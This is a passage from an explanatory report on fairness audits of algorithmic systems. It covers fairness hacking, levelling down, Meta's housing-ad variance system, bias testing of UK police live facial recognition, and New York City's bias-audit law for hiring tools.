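| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

On average, logistic regression was about twice as unfair as the alternatives. A developer who used only the division in the last column would have chosen it as the fairest of the four. A developer could make this mistake in good faith or deliberately search for such a division. The experiment is small and doesn't establish how often either happens. Black and colleagues recommend that developers repeat their fairness tests over several divisions and report confidence intervals, as they already do for accuracy.

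The kind of error also affects how badly selection misleads. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors like those in the 20-model example cause only a weak form of Goodhart's law. If a few errors are enormous, the highest-scoring options can be worse than those scoring slightly lower. A processing mistake that dropped most of the rejected women from a vendor's records would be such an error, so a surprisingly good ratio deserves as careful a check as a bad one.

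### Closing the gap by making people worse off

A fresh sample protects against a ratio that only looks better, but a developer can also raise the true ratio without helping anyone. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.70. The employer could reach 0.80 and pass the audit by selecting either 50 more women or 63 fewer men, but women would gain nothing from the second change.

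Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. The practice is much older than software. When Jackson, Mississippi had to desegregate its public swimming pools, it closed them all, which made access equal by leaving both Black and white residents without public pools. The US Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1971.

Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developers first flag more of the borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point further false alarms become unacceptable, and part of the gap remains. The developers can still close it by changing some white patients from high risk to low risk, but then more white patients go without follow-up and no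 Black patient is better off.

Developers can make some people in the better-off group worse off without intending to. They usually look for the most accurate model that treats the groups equally, and changing the model's borderline decisions reduces accuracy least, because its predictions there are close to guesses. Both groups have borderline cases, so the way to equalize them with the least loss of accuracy is to move some people in the worse-off group up and some in the better-off group down. Moving only the worse-off group up would reduce accuracy more, because it would mean overriding more confident predictions.

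To see whether this happens in practice, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, a similar toolkit, on standard datasets about income and credit. In the results they report, the software narrowed the gap by raising the rate for one group and lowering it for the other. Developers can easily miss this because the usual report gives only the difference between the groups, not each group's rate. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of image-recognition systems, in which most fairness methods reduced the average detection rate for every group.

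The objection is weaker in hiring than in medicine. An employer with 50 interview slots can't interview more women without interviewing fewer men, and Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that equality can require taking away an unjustified advantage when people compete for something scarce. A correct cancer prediction for one patient doesn't prevent a correct prediction for another, although follow-up scans might be scarce.

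They propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead. For example, the system might have to catch at least 85% of future cancers among Black patients and at least 85% among white patients. Nobody can meet that requirement by making a group worse off. They still see a use for measures of equality as a warning that a system treats groups differently, but they are concerned about developers who use the same measures to decide which model to deploy.

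### Selecting people who are then harmed

In levelling down, the worse-off group gains nothing. It can also lose. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a bank that has to approve loans for Black and white applicants at equal rates. They assumed that a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repaying a loan and falls by 150 after a default. If p is the probability of repayment, the expected change is:

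75p − 150(1 − p)

A borrower gains points on average only when their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. A borrower with an 80% chance gains 30 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 15.

Suppose the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. Without a fairness rule, it lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and their scores tend to rise. If it must approve both groups at the same rate, it profits most by approving fewer white applicants and more Black applicants. Black applicants in the data had lower scores on average, so the bank lends to some whose chance of repaying is below two-thirds. When Liu and colleagues simulated this with 301,536 credit scores from 2003, the Black group's average score fell.

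The result depends on how much a default costs the bank compared with what a repaid loan earns. When the ratio was ten to one, the bank lent so cautiously to everyone that equal approval rates didn't cause a decline. Requiring the bank to approve equal shares of the people who would repay, a measure known as equal opportunity, didn't cause a decline in either case.

This model covers one round of lending and assumes that people who don't get a loan neither gain nor lose. It also lets the bank set different cut-offs by race, which could be illegal. The most important qualification is that if the bank underestimates how likely Black applicants are to repay, equal approval rates are less likely to harm them and more likely to help. People often demand equal rates precisely because they suspect the scores are too low. The simulation is therefore a good reason to follow up on the people a tool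 selects, but not to assume that equal rates hurt them. Employers could do similar damage by hiring people to improve a ratio and then dismissing them for lack of training.

Later work on these delayed effects includes *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), which addresses how to build a guarantee into the system, and *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026).

### Meta's housing advertisements

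Simulations and stored datasets can't show how a company behaves when it must meet a fairness target in a live system. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is one of the few companies that outsiders have examined in this situation. Even if an advertiser aims an ad at everyone, Meta's software decides who sees it, partly by predicting who will click. The US Justice Department alleged that this led to discrimination in housing ads. In a 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to run a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which compares the people who see a housing ad with the people who could have seen it.

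"Variance" here doesn't have its usual statistical meaning. For gender, the formula is:

variance = ½ × (|Eₘ − Dₘ| + |E_f − D_f|)

For gender, Meta's system compares the share of an ad's impressions (showings of the ad) that went to men or to women with the share they would get if the ad followed the overall pattern for all ads that eligible users saw in the past 30 days. If men's share should be 50% and is actually 40%, the variance is 10%. For ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta has to keep the variance by gender to 10% or less on 91.7% of ads, and the variance by race to 10% or less on 81%. The system does this by changing the bids that Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that if too many men are seeing an ad, the system tries to slow its delivery to men or speed up its delivery to women.

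Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, first looked for weaknesses in the target itself. Because the target counts impressions rather than people, showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. The target also gives every ad the same weight, however many people see it. The race target allows Meta to exceed the limit on 19% of ads. If those were the 19% with the most impressions, about 79% of all impressions could escape the limit. That estimate comes from a sample of political ads, and Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta does this.

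They then tested the system from the outside with 36 pairs of identical ads, each with a budget of $20 for 24 hours. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turns the system on. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services rather than housing, because Meta can reject housing ads that lack the label. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

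The system worked by the settlement's measure. In all 18 pairs that tested for race, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. But the ads also reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the system, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. In four of the six tests with the hair-product ad, the live system levelled down, meaning that fewer people in both groups saw the ad.

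The finding on variance is less secure than the findings on reach and cost. Outsiders can't see the shares Meta aims for, so Imana and colleagues estimated them from the ads that ran with VRS on, which assumes VRS works. Their figures for reach and cost don't depend on that assumption. But the two ads in each pair went to different audiences, so competition from other advertisers could explain some of the difference. Genuine housing ads might also behave differently.

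Guidehouse, the firm Meta pays to check its compliance, would not have discovered the higher cost because the summary figures Meta sends it for each ad don't include cost. The loss of reach was avoidable. When Imana and colleagues divided the $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, the ads generally reached more people in every group than under Meta's system.

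Meta also applies VRS to job and credit ads, where the settlement doesn't set a target. Without VRS, about 60–65% of the people who saw the hair-product ad were Black. With the housing label the figure was 43–44%, but with a job or credit label it was still 55–60%. This is evidence for binding targets, because Meta changed its delivery much more where it had to meet one than where it had only volunteered. But the housing target was flawed because it left out how many people saw the ad.

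### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

A company can also leave the model alone and change the test. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two ways to do this. The company can add or remove groups from the analysis, or it can search for a measure on which the system looks fair. The search often succeeds because fairness measures conflict. In the earlier example, the tool had an impact ratio of 0.5, but groups A and B were exactly equal on two other measures, and a vendor could truthfully publish either of those results.

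With four measures, five ways of grouping applicants and three periods of data, a vendor has 60 possible results to choose from, and the customer sees only one. A critic determined to condemn the tool can likewise publish the worst of the 60. The argument over the reoffending scores arose partly because ProPublica and Northpointe, the company behind the scores, relied on different measures. They could reach opposite conclusions without manipulating anything, and *Fairness Hacking* doesn't accuse either side of manipulation.

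The choice of data can matter as much. In another experiment in *D-Hacking*, a logistic regression model trained on mortgage records from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, had a gap between men and women of 8.7 percentage points in that county and 30.6 points in a more rural part of the Boston area. A lender that operated in both places could have reported only the smaller figure.

Black and colleagues suggest that companies commit to a testing plan in advance and keep a record of every analysis they run. A plan is less of a safeguard when the data already exist, since the company may have looked at the data before writing the plan. A regulator could also test models on a set of hypothetical applicants that it keeps secret. It would have to update the set regularly, because developers who get enough attempts can fit their models even to data they never see. Some companies may deliberately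 deceive their auditors, which is a reason to give auditors independent access to the system and its records.

### When optimising for fairness works

An audit would be pointless if it never led anyone to change a tool, so a developer who works to improve the ratio is using the audit as intended.

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Kim and colleagues, 2024) argues that the law should require a company to search for less discriminatory models before it uses one. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method for finding such models in consumer finance without giving up the performance that the lender needs. Emily Black and Talia Gillis, who each worked on one of these proposals, also wrote *D-Hacking* with Zara Hall. The proposals are compatible with that paper because a company can search widely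 and then check what it finds on fresh data.

There is good evidence that searching for a fairer model can succeed. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) trained many models on small samples and then measured each on the full population, so the differences between them weren't due to luck in testing. On many of the datasets, the gap in selection rates varied much more from model to model than accuracy did. A developer can therefore find a substantially fairer model by retraining, with little loss of accuracy. Under the paper's stopping rule, the developer stops retraining when the estimated upper limit on the gain from another attempt falls below an amount they have chosen.

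The 20 models in the earlier example were all equally unfair, so the vendor had nothing but luck to select for. Suppose instead that their true ratios vary around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the standard error of the test. The share of the apparent improvement that is real is then:

0.05² / (0.05² + 0.05²) = ½

On average, the best of the 20 models will have a measured ratio of about 0.88 and a true ratio of about 0.82. The search has produced a fairer model, but not as fair as the measurement suggests. In roughly a third of such searches, that model's true ratio will still be below 0.8, and the vendor needs the fresh sample to find out whether this has happened.

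Testing on a fresh sample won't reveal levelling down or harm to the people selected, because in those cases the ratio really has improved. To detect levelling down, the developer has to compare each group's selection rate before and after the change. To detect harm, someone has to find out how the selected people fared. If an employer raises women's pass rate from 35% to 40% by dropping a requirement unrelated to the job, and the additional women do the work as well as everyone else, the employer has improved the ratio in the way the audit was meant to encourage.

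## How a test result becomes a public claim of fairness

Few people who hear about a bias test read the report. They rely on a summary from the organisation that uses the system, a newspaper or a court, and a summary can leave out the conditions under which the result holds. British police forces' use of live facial recognition is a good case to study because the test reports and many of the forces' statements about them are public.

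A police force using live facial recognition points cameras at a busy street, usually from a marked van. The software converts each passing face into numbers and compares it with photographs of people on a watchlist, such as suspects and missing children. If the similarity score reaches a threshold the force chose, the software alerts an officer, who compares the two images and decides whether to stop the person. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts, but the software misses more people on the watchlist. A tester looking for bias has to check whether the software recognises watchlisted people at the same rate in each group, and whether it falsely matches everyone else at the same rate.

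### A duty to check

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, took South Wales Police to court over its use of facial recognition, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. Among other failings, the force had not checked whether its software was biased by race or sex. The public sector equality duty requires British public bodies to consider how their policies could affect different groups. The court called it a "duty of process and not outcome", according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment*.

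The public sector equality duty requires a police force to make reasonable enquiries about bias, but it sets no maximum difference in error rates between groups. In *Bridges*, the court criticised South Wales Police for failing to check for bias, but did not find that the software was biased. After the judgment, a force that wanted to use facial recognition needed a test, but it was less clear what result would be good enough.

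### The 2022 test in London and Cardiff

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police hired the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, to test NEC's NeoFace, the software they both used. In July and August 2022, 405 people, mostly extras from acting agencies with some police cadets, walked past the cameras during five real deployments. NPL later replayed the footage through the software, using a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The Met's real watchlists had never exceeded 10,000, but NPL used a much larger one to produce enough false matches to analyse.

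The results for about 4,000 passes appear in Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*:

| Threshold | People falsely matched | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 33 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 15 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of all passes | | 26% | 29% | 45% |

The imbalance between ethnic groups was statistically significant at a setting of 0.56 but not at 0.60, the software's default and the setting the Met then used. Mansfield advised forces to use 0.60 or above where they could, and warned that if a force's settings allowed more false alerts, those alerts would probably fall disproportionately on Black and Asian people.

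Mansfield also concluded that the software was "equitable" at 0.60 and above. That conclusion depends on NPL's definition, which counted a system as equitable if the groups' results were identical, if the differences between them were not statistically significant, or if the differences were too small to matter in practice. Under the second condition, a system counts as equitable when the test has too little data to detect a difference.

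Seven people are very little data. If Black people were twice as likely as everyone else to be falsely matched, they would make up about 45% of the people falsely matched, instead of 29%. With seven people, a one-sided test at the 5% level would detect this difference only if at least five of the seven were Black, which would happen about 15% of the time.

None of the seven people falsely matched was white. If everyone were equally likely to be falsely matched, the chance of that would be 0.55⁷, or about 1.5%. The seven false matches are therefore poor evidence of equal treatment, especially as the software also falsely matched few white people at the lower thresholds. They don't prove bias either, because nobody planned the comparison before seeing the results.

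The gap in recognising people on the watchlist was closer to statistical significance. At 0.60 the software recognised Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90%. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if chance were the only cause, was 0.051. NPL's cut-off was 0.05, so it counted the gap as not significant. NPL made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two would come close to the cut-off by chance. Even so, a p-value of 0.051 is a weak basis for telling Black women that the software works equally well for them.

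NPL's third condition is easier to defend. Mansfield used searches with still photographs to estimate the risk of a false match against a watchlist of 10,000. At 0.60, the risk was about 1 in 4,300 for Black men, 1 in 4,700 for Black women, and below 1 in 10,000 for white men and women. In these estimates the risk was at least twice as high for Black people, but it was small for everyone. A force could reasonably argue that a difference of this size is tolerable, but it would have to admit that there may be a difference. It doesn't have to admit this if it says only that the software is equitable.

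### How the claim grew

The police's own summary was awkwardly worded but close to the technical finding. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, from the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, said there were settings with "no statistical significance between demographic performance". ID Tech, a trade publication, reported the same finding but added "in other words, bias was eliminated from the system", which nobody at NPL had claimed.

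Critics also overstated the results. Big Brother Watch (2023), a civil liberties group, said the report "confirms that live facial recognition does have significant race and sex biases". This was right about race at the lower thresholds, but the results by sex were nearly even, with 16 women and 17 men among the 33 people falsely matched at a threshold of 0.56.

The Met continued to use the technology and cited the absence of statistically significant bias at 0.60 or higher. In August 2025, as the Met prepared to use facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival, a festival of Afro-Caribbean culture, a sociologist who had reviewed its early trials, Pete Fussey, objected. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* quotes him as saying that the Met's "decisive conclusions" rested on "just seven false matches". The software falsely matched seven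 people, who set off twelve false alerts. With its default settings for detecting faces, it falsely matched six people, who set off ten, but Fussey's objection holds with any of these numbers.

Fussey also said that NPL had not assessed false matches at 0.64, the threshold the Met had since adopted, but NPL did test that setting and found none. A test with no false matches can't show who would be falsely matched when the software does make a mistake. It is good evidence that mistakes are rare, though, and raising the threshold from 0.60 was an improvement for every group.

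The Met replied that the technology was "reliable and effective", and that in 2024 only 1 in more than 33,000 "potential matches" was inaccurate. Court papers give almost the same number, but for faces scanned. Between January and early September 2024, the cameras scanned 33,435 faces for each false alert, which measures the risk to a passer-by. In the same period 2.1% of alerts were false, or about 1 in 48, which measures how far an officer should trust an alert. A reader would naturally take "potential matches" to mean alerts, and so would underestimate the share of alerts that were false by a factor of about 700.

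### What the High Court decided

In February 2024, police officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge because the software had matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist. The officers questioned Thompson and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints. A match between brothers is weak evidence of racial bias, but the case shows what a false alert can lead to even when officers doubt it, as these officers did.

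Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy the Met adopted in September 2024. They argued that it left officers too much freedom to decide where to use the technology and whom to look for. The High Court disagreed and dismissed the claim in April 2026. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, called the ruling an "important victory for public safety".

Holgate and Farbey (2026) did not rule on bias in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*. They recorded that Thompson and Carlo made no claim under the public sector equality duty. Nobody referred the judges to the text of the NPL report, and they relied on a witness statement by Lindsey Chiswick, the Met's director of performance and insight, who said the report found no statistically significant differences by gender or race. Nobody disputed her description, NPL's methods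 or its conclusions from the test.

A court that hears only one side's account of a test, and no objection to it, has no reason to look for problems in it. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) says the judges were "not persuaded that discrimination concerns affected the lawfulness of the Policy" on the arguments and evidence before them. A court could reach a different result in a case where someone argues the point properly.

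Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, academics who study the use of probabilistic tools in criminal justice, asked why nobody had challenged NPL's method even though NPL acknowledges that the test has limits. They also pointed out that a difference in error rates can be unfair in practice even if it isn't statistically significant. In *Bridges* the court faulted a police force for not checking for bias, and in *Thompson* nobody asked the court whether the Met's check was adequate, so neither judgment settles how good a test has to be.

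### Essex begins with borrowed evidence

Essex Police started using live facial recognition in August 2024, with software from a different company, Corsight. The force had no NPL test of this software. It asked its supplier for evidence of independent bias testing and received the results of two American tests from 2022, one by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other by the Department of Homeland Security (Jennings, 2026, *Equality impact assessment*).

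According to the NIST figures that Corsight supplied, the software incorrectly matched two different people in 0.11% of comparisons for Black women and 0.05% for white women, with white and Black men in between. Subtracting the lower rate from the higher gives a "bias differential" of 0.0006, and the force repeated the supplier's claim that this was the lowest of any software tested. Dividing the higher rate by the lower, as auditors do for an impact ratio, shows that the error rate for Black women was 2.2 times that for white women.

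Computer Weekly could not find support for the 0.0006 figure on NIST's website. NIST did publish a ratio between the groups with the most and fewest false matches, across a wider range of ages and regions. Corsight's software had a ratio of 113, and at least 21 other products had lower ratios. Corsight called the article "partial, manipulated and misleading" but did not say which facts were wrong.

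The NIST test also compared pairs of photographs, as an airport gate does when it checks a traveller against a passport, whereas police software compares each face with everyone on a watchlist. At a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 per comparison, a watchlist of 2,000 people, about the average in Essex, would produce roughly two false matches for every passer-by. Essex has had very few false alerts, so it must run the software at a much stricter setting than the one behind those figures. The Homeland Security test measured only how often the software recognised the right person, not how often it made false matches.

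An earlier version of the force's equality assessment also relied on NPL's test. It committed the force to a threshold of 0.6 or above, on the grounds that false matches were equitable at that level. But NPL had found this for NEC's software, and a score of 0.6 from another company's software doesn't mean the same thing. Essex has used 0.55 in every deployment. Karen Yeung, a professor at Birmingham Law School, told Computer Weekly that the assessment was "clearly inadequate".

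The force had run its own test in July 2024, trying the software over two days on police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. There were no false matches at a setting of 45, and Jennings reports that the results "indicated that the software / algorithm was safe to use" at that setting. Essex chose 55 anyway. When NPL later tested the software with a far larger watchlist, it found 48 false alerts at 45, and they were significantly more common for some groups than for others.

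### Two tests of the same software

Essex then did what critics had asked and commissioned two independent studies. In February 2025, researchers from the University of Cambridge had 188 actors walk past the force's cameras in Chelmsford. NPL replayed its 2022 footage through Corsight's software and published the results as the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). At a threshold of 55:

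| | Cambridge | NPL |
|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | Live cameras in Chelmsford | Recorded footage from London and Cardiff |
| Participants | 188 | 401 |
| Watchlisted people recognised | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black people's recognition rate compared with white people's | About 10 points higher | 3.2 points higher |
| Statistically significant difference by ethnicity | Yes | No |

The software missed about half of the watchlisted people on Essex's own streets, but trade press articles give prominence to NPL's 89% figure. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* does this, though it reports both figures.

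In the 2022 results, NEC's software was slightly less likely to recognise Black people than white people, while Corsight's was more likely to recognise them. A higher chance of being recognised could benefit a missing child, but most people on a watchlist are there because the police want to find or arrest them. Matt Bland, a criminologist who worked on the Cambridge study, told Wilding and Booth that an offender who passes the cameras in Essex is more likely to be identified if they are Black, which he thought "warrants further investigation" (*Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*).

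Both studies found a gap in the same direction. In NPL's test, the standard error for each group's recognition rate was 1.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference in rates between Black and white people runs from about −1 to 7 points. That result is consistent with either no difference or a fairly large one.

The gap was wider among men: the software recognised 94.3% of Black men and 86.5% of white men. NPL tested all six combinations of ethnicity and gender together and got a p-value of 0.15, which is far from statistically significant. Comparing only Black and white men, using NPL's published standard errors, gives a p-value of about 0.002. That exaggerates the evidence, because these were the most extreme of the six groups. A common correction, multiplying by the 15 possible pairs of groups, raises it to about 0.04. But the Black participants' higher rate was partly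 due to more of them taking part on the day when the software recognised people best. NPL's data therefore neither confirm the Cambridge finding nor give much reason to dismiss it.

Both studies produced very few false matches. In the Cambridge test, the software misidentified six people, four of whom were Black, although Black people made up only 23.8% of the observations. If false matches were equally likely for everyone, the chance of four or more of the six being Black would be about 3%, and the researchers thought the result "unlikely to be due to chance alone". This is suggestive, but Fussey's objection to a conclusion based on seven people applies equally to one based on six.

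In the National Physical Laboratory's test, an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man set off seven false alerts between them at a threshold of 55. The laboratory acknowledged that the number of alerts was "too low to reveal demographic variation", but still declared the software equitable at this threshold, partly because the variation in false alerts was not statistically significant. At 50, where there were 21 false alerts, the variation was significant. The false alert rate was 1.71% for Black people, 0.20% for Asian people and zero for white people, again with a watchlist far larger than any force uses.

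The two statements about threshold 55 are consistent under NPL's definitions, but they affect readers very differently. A police force has an obvious reason to quote the one containing "equitable".

### The pause and the decision to resume

Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition on 26 August 2025. The public learned of the pause the following March, from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The force has given more than one explanation. Jennings reports that the pause followed three false alerts in nine days, and also lists it among the responses to the Cambridge study. The force's later public statement, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), gives the Cambridge findings as the reason.

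The three false alerts had different causes. One came from a photograph that the system should have rejected for low quality. Another scored just above the threshold. The third matched a good-quality photograph of a missing child, taken from the side, to a person who looked very similar. It scored 75, although NPL had found no false alerts above 61. The force and Corsight raised the minimum image sizes the system would accept.

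Corsight also updated its software to reduce the difference in recognition rates. Essex Police reports that the company "has since confirmed" that it made progress and is working on further improvements. The force had relied on the same kind of evidence, a supplier's assurance about its own product, when it bought the software. A repeat of the Cambridge test would be more convincing.

The force then consulted Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, who advised against a threshold below 50 except in cases of exceptional need. He also said that the results did not support going above 55, because the police would miss more dangerous offenders. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 55 to 60 reduced the false alerts from seven to two and the recognition rate from 89.3% to 86.7%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad it is to stop an innocent person compared with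 missing a wanted one, which neither a test nor scientific expertise alone can determine.

An independent data ethics committee advised Essex not to favour one study over the other. The force says it followed this advice, and it resumed deployments in April 2026. It said it was confident that its policing was equitable at a threshold of 55, with "no evidence of demographic disparity in outcomes".

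There is a reasonable case for resuming. Before the pause, Essex had scanned 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments, which led to 350 correct alerts, 120 arrests and four false alerts. That is about one false alert per 650,000 faces, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000 that national police guidance suggests. The force had also found missing people and others at risk of harm. Officers check every alert before they act, and the force now plans to review its alerts and their outcomes every quarter by age, gender and ethnicity. Essex also argues that other ways of finding suspects can be more intrusive. Big Brother Watch counters that the Cambridge researchers found no noticeable effect on crime, though a force could still value the arrests for their own sake.

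Essex Police's claims about bias go further than this evidence. The force told the public that neither study found evidence that the software "disproportionately or excessively falsely identifies individuals". But NPL found significantly unequal false alerts at thresholds of 50 and below. Jennings reports that Cambridge found no disparity in incorrect identifications at a threshold of 55, while Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified were Black. Wilding and Booth don't give the threshold for those six, so the two accounts may refer to different settings. Either way, a public statement about both studies that doesn't mention thresholds is misleading.

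A more basic problem is that the claim about outcomes doesn't address the Cambridge finding, which was about who triggers an alert. The force examined its past deployments and found no sign of a disparity "following an alert, intervention, or arrest". Suppose 100 Black and 100 white suspects walk past the cameras, and the software recognises 60 of the Black suspects and 50 of the white ones. If officers arrest half of those recognised in each group, they will arrest 30 Black suspects and 25 white ones, but an analysis that starts with the alerts will show equal treatment.

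To find such a difference, the force would need to know who was on the watchlist and who walked past unrecognised. It does not normally record the demographics of its watchlists because, it says, it chooses people using crime data and intelligence, not personal characteristics. Nobody can count the wanted people the software misses in an ordinary deployment, which is why the Cambridge researchers used actors.

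Figures published since the restart have the same limitation. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, based on a company announcement, reports 22 deployments, 353,000 faces, 173 alerts and 57 arrests. The absence of false matches isn't evidence that the update worked, because at the earlier rate of one false alert per 650,000 faces, the force would have had about a 58% chance of seeing none among 353,000.

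Essex deserves some credit for commissioning tests that could embarrass it, publishing the results and stopping its use of the system for months. The decision to resume may also have been right, but the force justified it poorly to the public. "We think the remaining risk of bias is small enough to accept" would have been more accurate than "no evidence of demographic disparity". Other forces will face the same choice. The Home Office plans to increase the number of facial recognition vans in England and Wales from 10 to 50, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

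### When the result is unfavourable

NPL has also tested software that police use to search the Police National Database for a face, such as one from a security camera, and this time it found bias. In its *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the Home Office responded that the police were confident that their training and working practices "protect the public from the identified bias". The Home Office also said it wanted to remove bias from such software entirely, and it asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

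The police cited NPL's test to support using live facial recognition when it found no significant bias, but officials cited safeguards such as human checks when NPL found bias in the database software. Those checks may well prevent some of the harm, and withdrawing a search tool would have drawbacks too. But if a force would continue after either result, the test isn't what justifies the decision, and the force should explain what does. Forces also need evidence that the safeguards work, such as how often officers reject false matches and whether they do so equally well for each group.

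HireVue's press release about its hiring audit left out a warning from the auditor, ORCAA, that the case might not be typical. Anyone who compared the release with ORCAA's report could see the omission. With live facial recognition, the testers themselves did the most to turn the result into a claim of fairness, because they defined "equitable" to include differences that they had too little data to detect. A police force can quote that verdict accurately and still mislead everyone who takes the word in its ordinary sense.

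### Whether labels change what people accept

In its equality assessment, Essex also notes that Corsight achieved accreditation under ISO 42001 in March 2025, and describes the standard as part of the force's "reassurance to communities". ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, so a company can meet it and still sell software that recognises some groups better than others. Few people would know this from seeing the certificate.

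There is little evidence on how much such labels influence people. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people about AI systems with and without a label indicating that an auditor had found them trustworthy. The label increased people's trust and their stated willingness to use the systems, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought a label could address worries about privacy more easily than worries about how well a system performs.

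The participants judged described scenarios, and people who pass a police camera don't choose whether to use it. The survey also doesn't show whether people would notice that a label covered less than they assumed. Researchers could study this by showing one group a test's actual finding, such as "seven false alerts, too few to compare ethnic groups", showing another group the word "equitable", and asking both whether the police should use the system.

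In Essex, criminologists collected 115 survey responses from the public and found that trust was the strongest predictor of support for live facial recognition. They did not test whether news of a bias audit increases that trust. A police force that wants public support has good reason to publicise a favourable test, but nobody has measured how much support the publicity brings.

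## What laws give an organisation in return for an audit

Some laws reward an organisation for testing a system, for example by permitting it to use the system or by helping it defend itself against a discrimination claim. These rewards are more definite than the trust a police force hopes to win by publicising a favourable test. They affect whether organisations test and whether they disclose the results.

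### What New York City requires

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, after its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had settled the details in the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

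The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to give job applicants a score, ranking or other simple label. It applies only if the employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that bases 40% of its decision on the tool's score, 30% on experience and 30% on an interview has to get an audit. If it instead gave the score and the interview 50% each, it could argue that it doesn't need one, even though the score would count for more than it did before.

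The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city doesn't license or approve auditors. A vendor can commission an audit of its own tool, but the employer remains responsible for making sure an audit has been done.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool selects people, the ratio compares selection rates. If it scores them, the ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor doesn't have to compare error rates or check whether high scorers do the job well. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the law also doesn't specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole decision process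 around it.

An employer that interviews only the highest scorers learns little from comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0. If the employer interviews the top 100 and 70 of them are men, it interviews 14% of the men and 6% of the women, a ratio of 0.43.

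The employer has to publish a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. It must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool, at least ten business days before it does. The notice has to explain how to ask for an alternative process if there is one, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

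The law sets no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms in its answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that an employer doesn't have to take any specific action because of the results. In one invented example in the city's rule, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, since the example includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom score above the median. But the employer could publish the table and keep using the tool without finding out whether they are.

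The employer doesn't need an audit of its own applicants either. It can rely on an audit of data pooled from several employers if it contributed some of the data or has never used the tool before. The rule sets no minimum contribution, and the department says the employers needn't have been hiring for the same type of position. If there are too few real records for what the rule calls a "statistically significant bias audit", the auditor can use test data instead. The department has not defined that phrase or set any requirements for test data.

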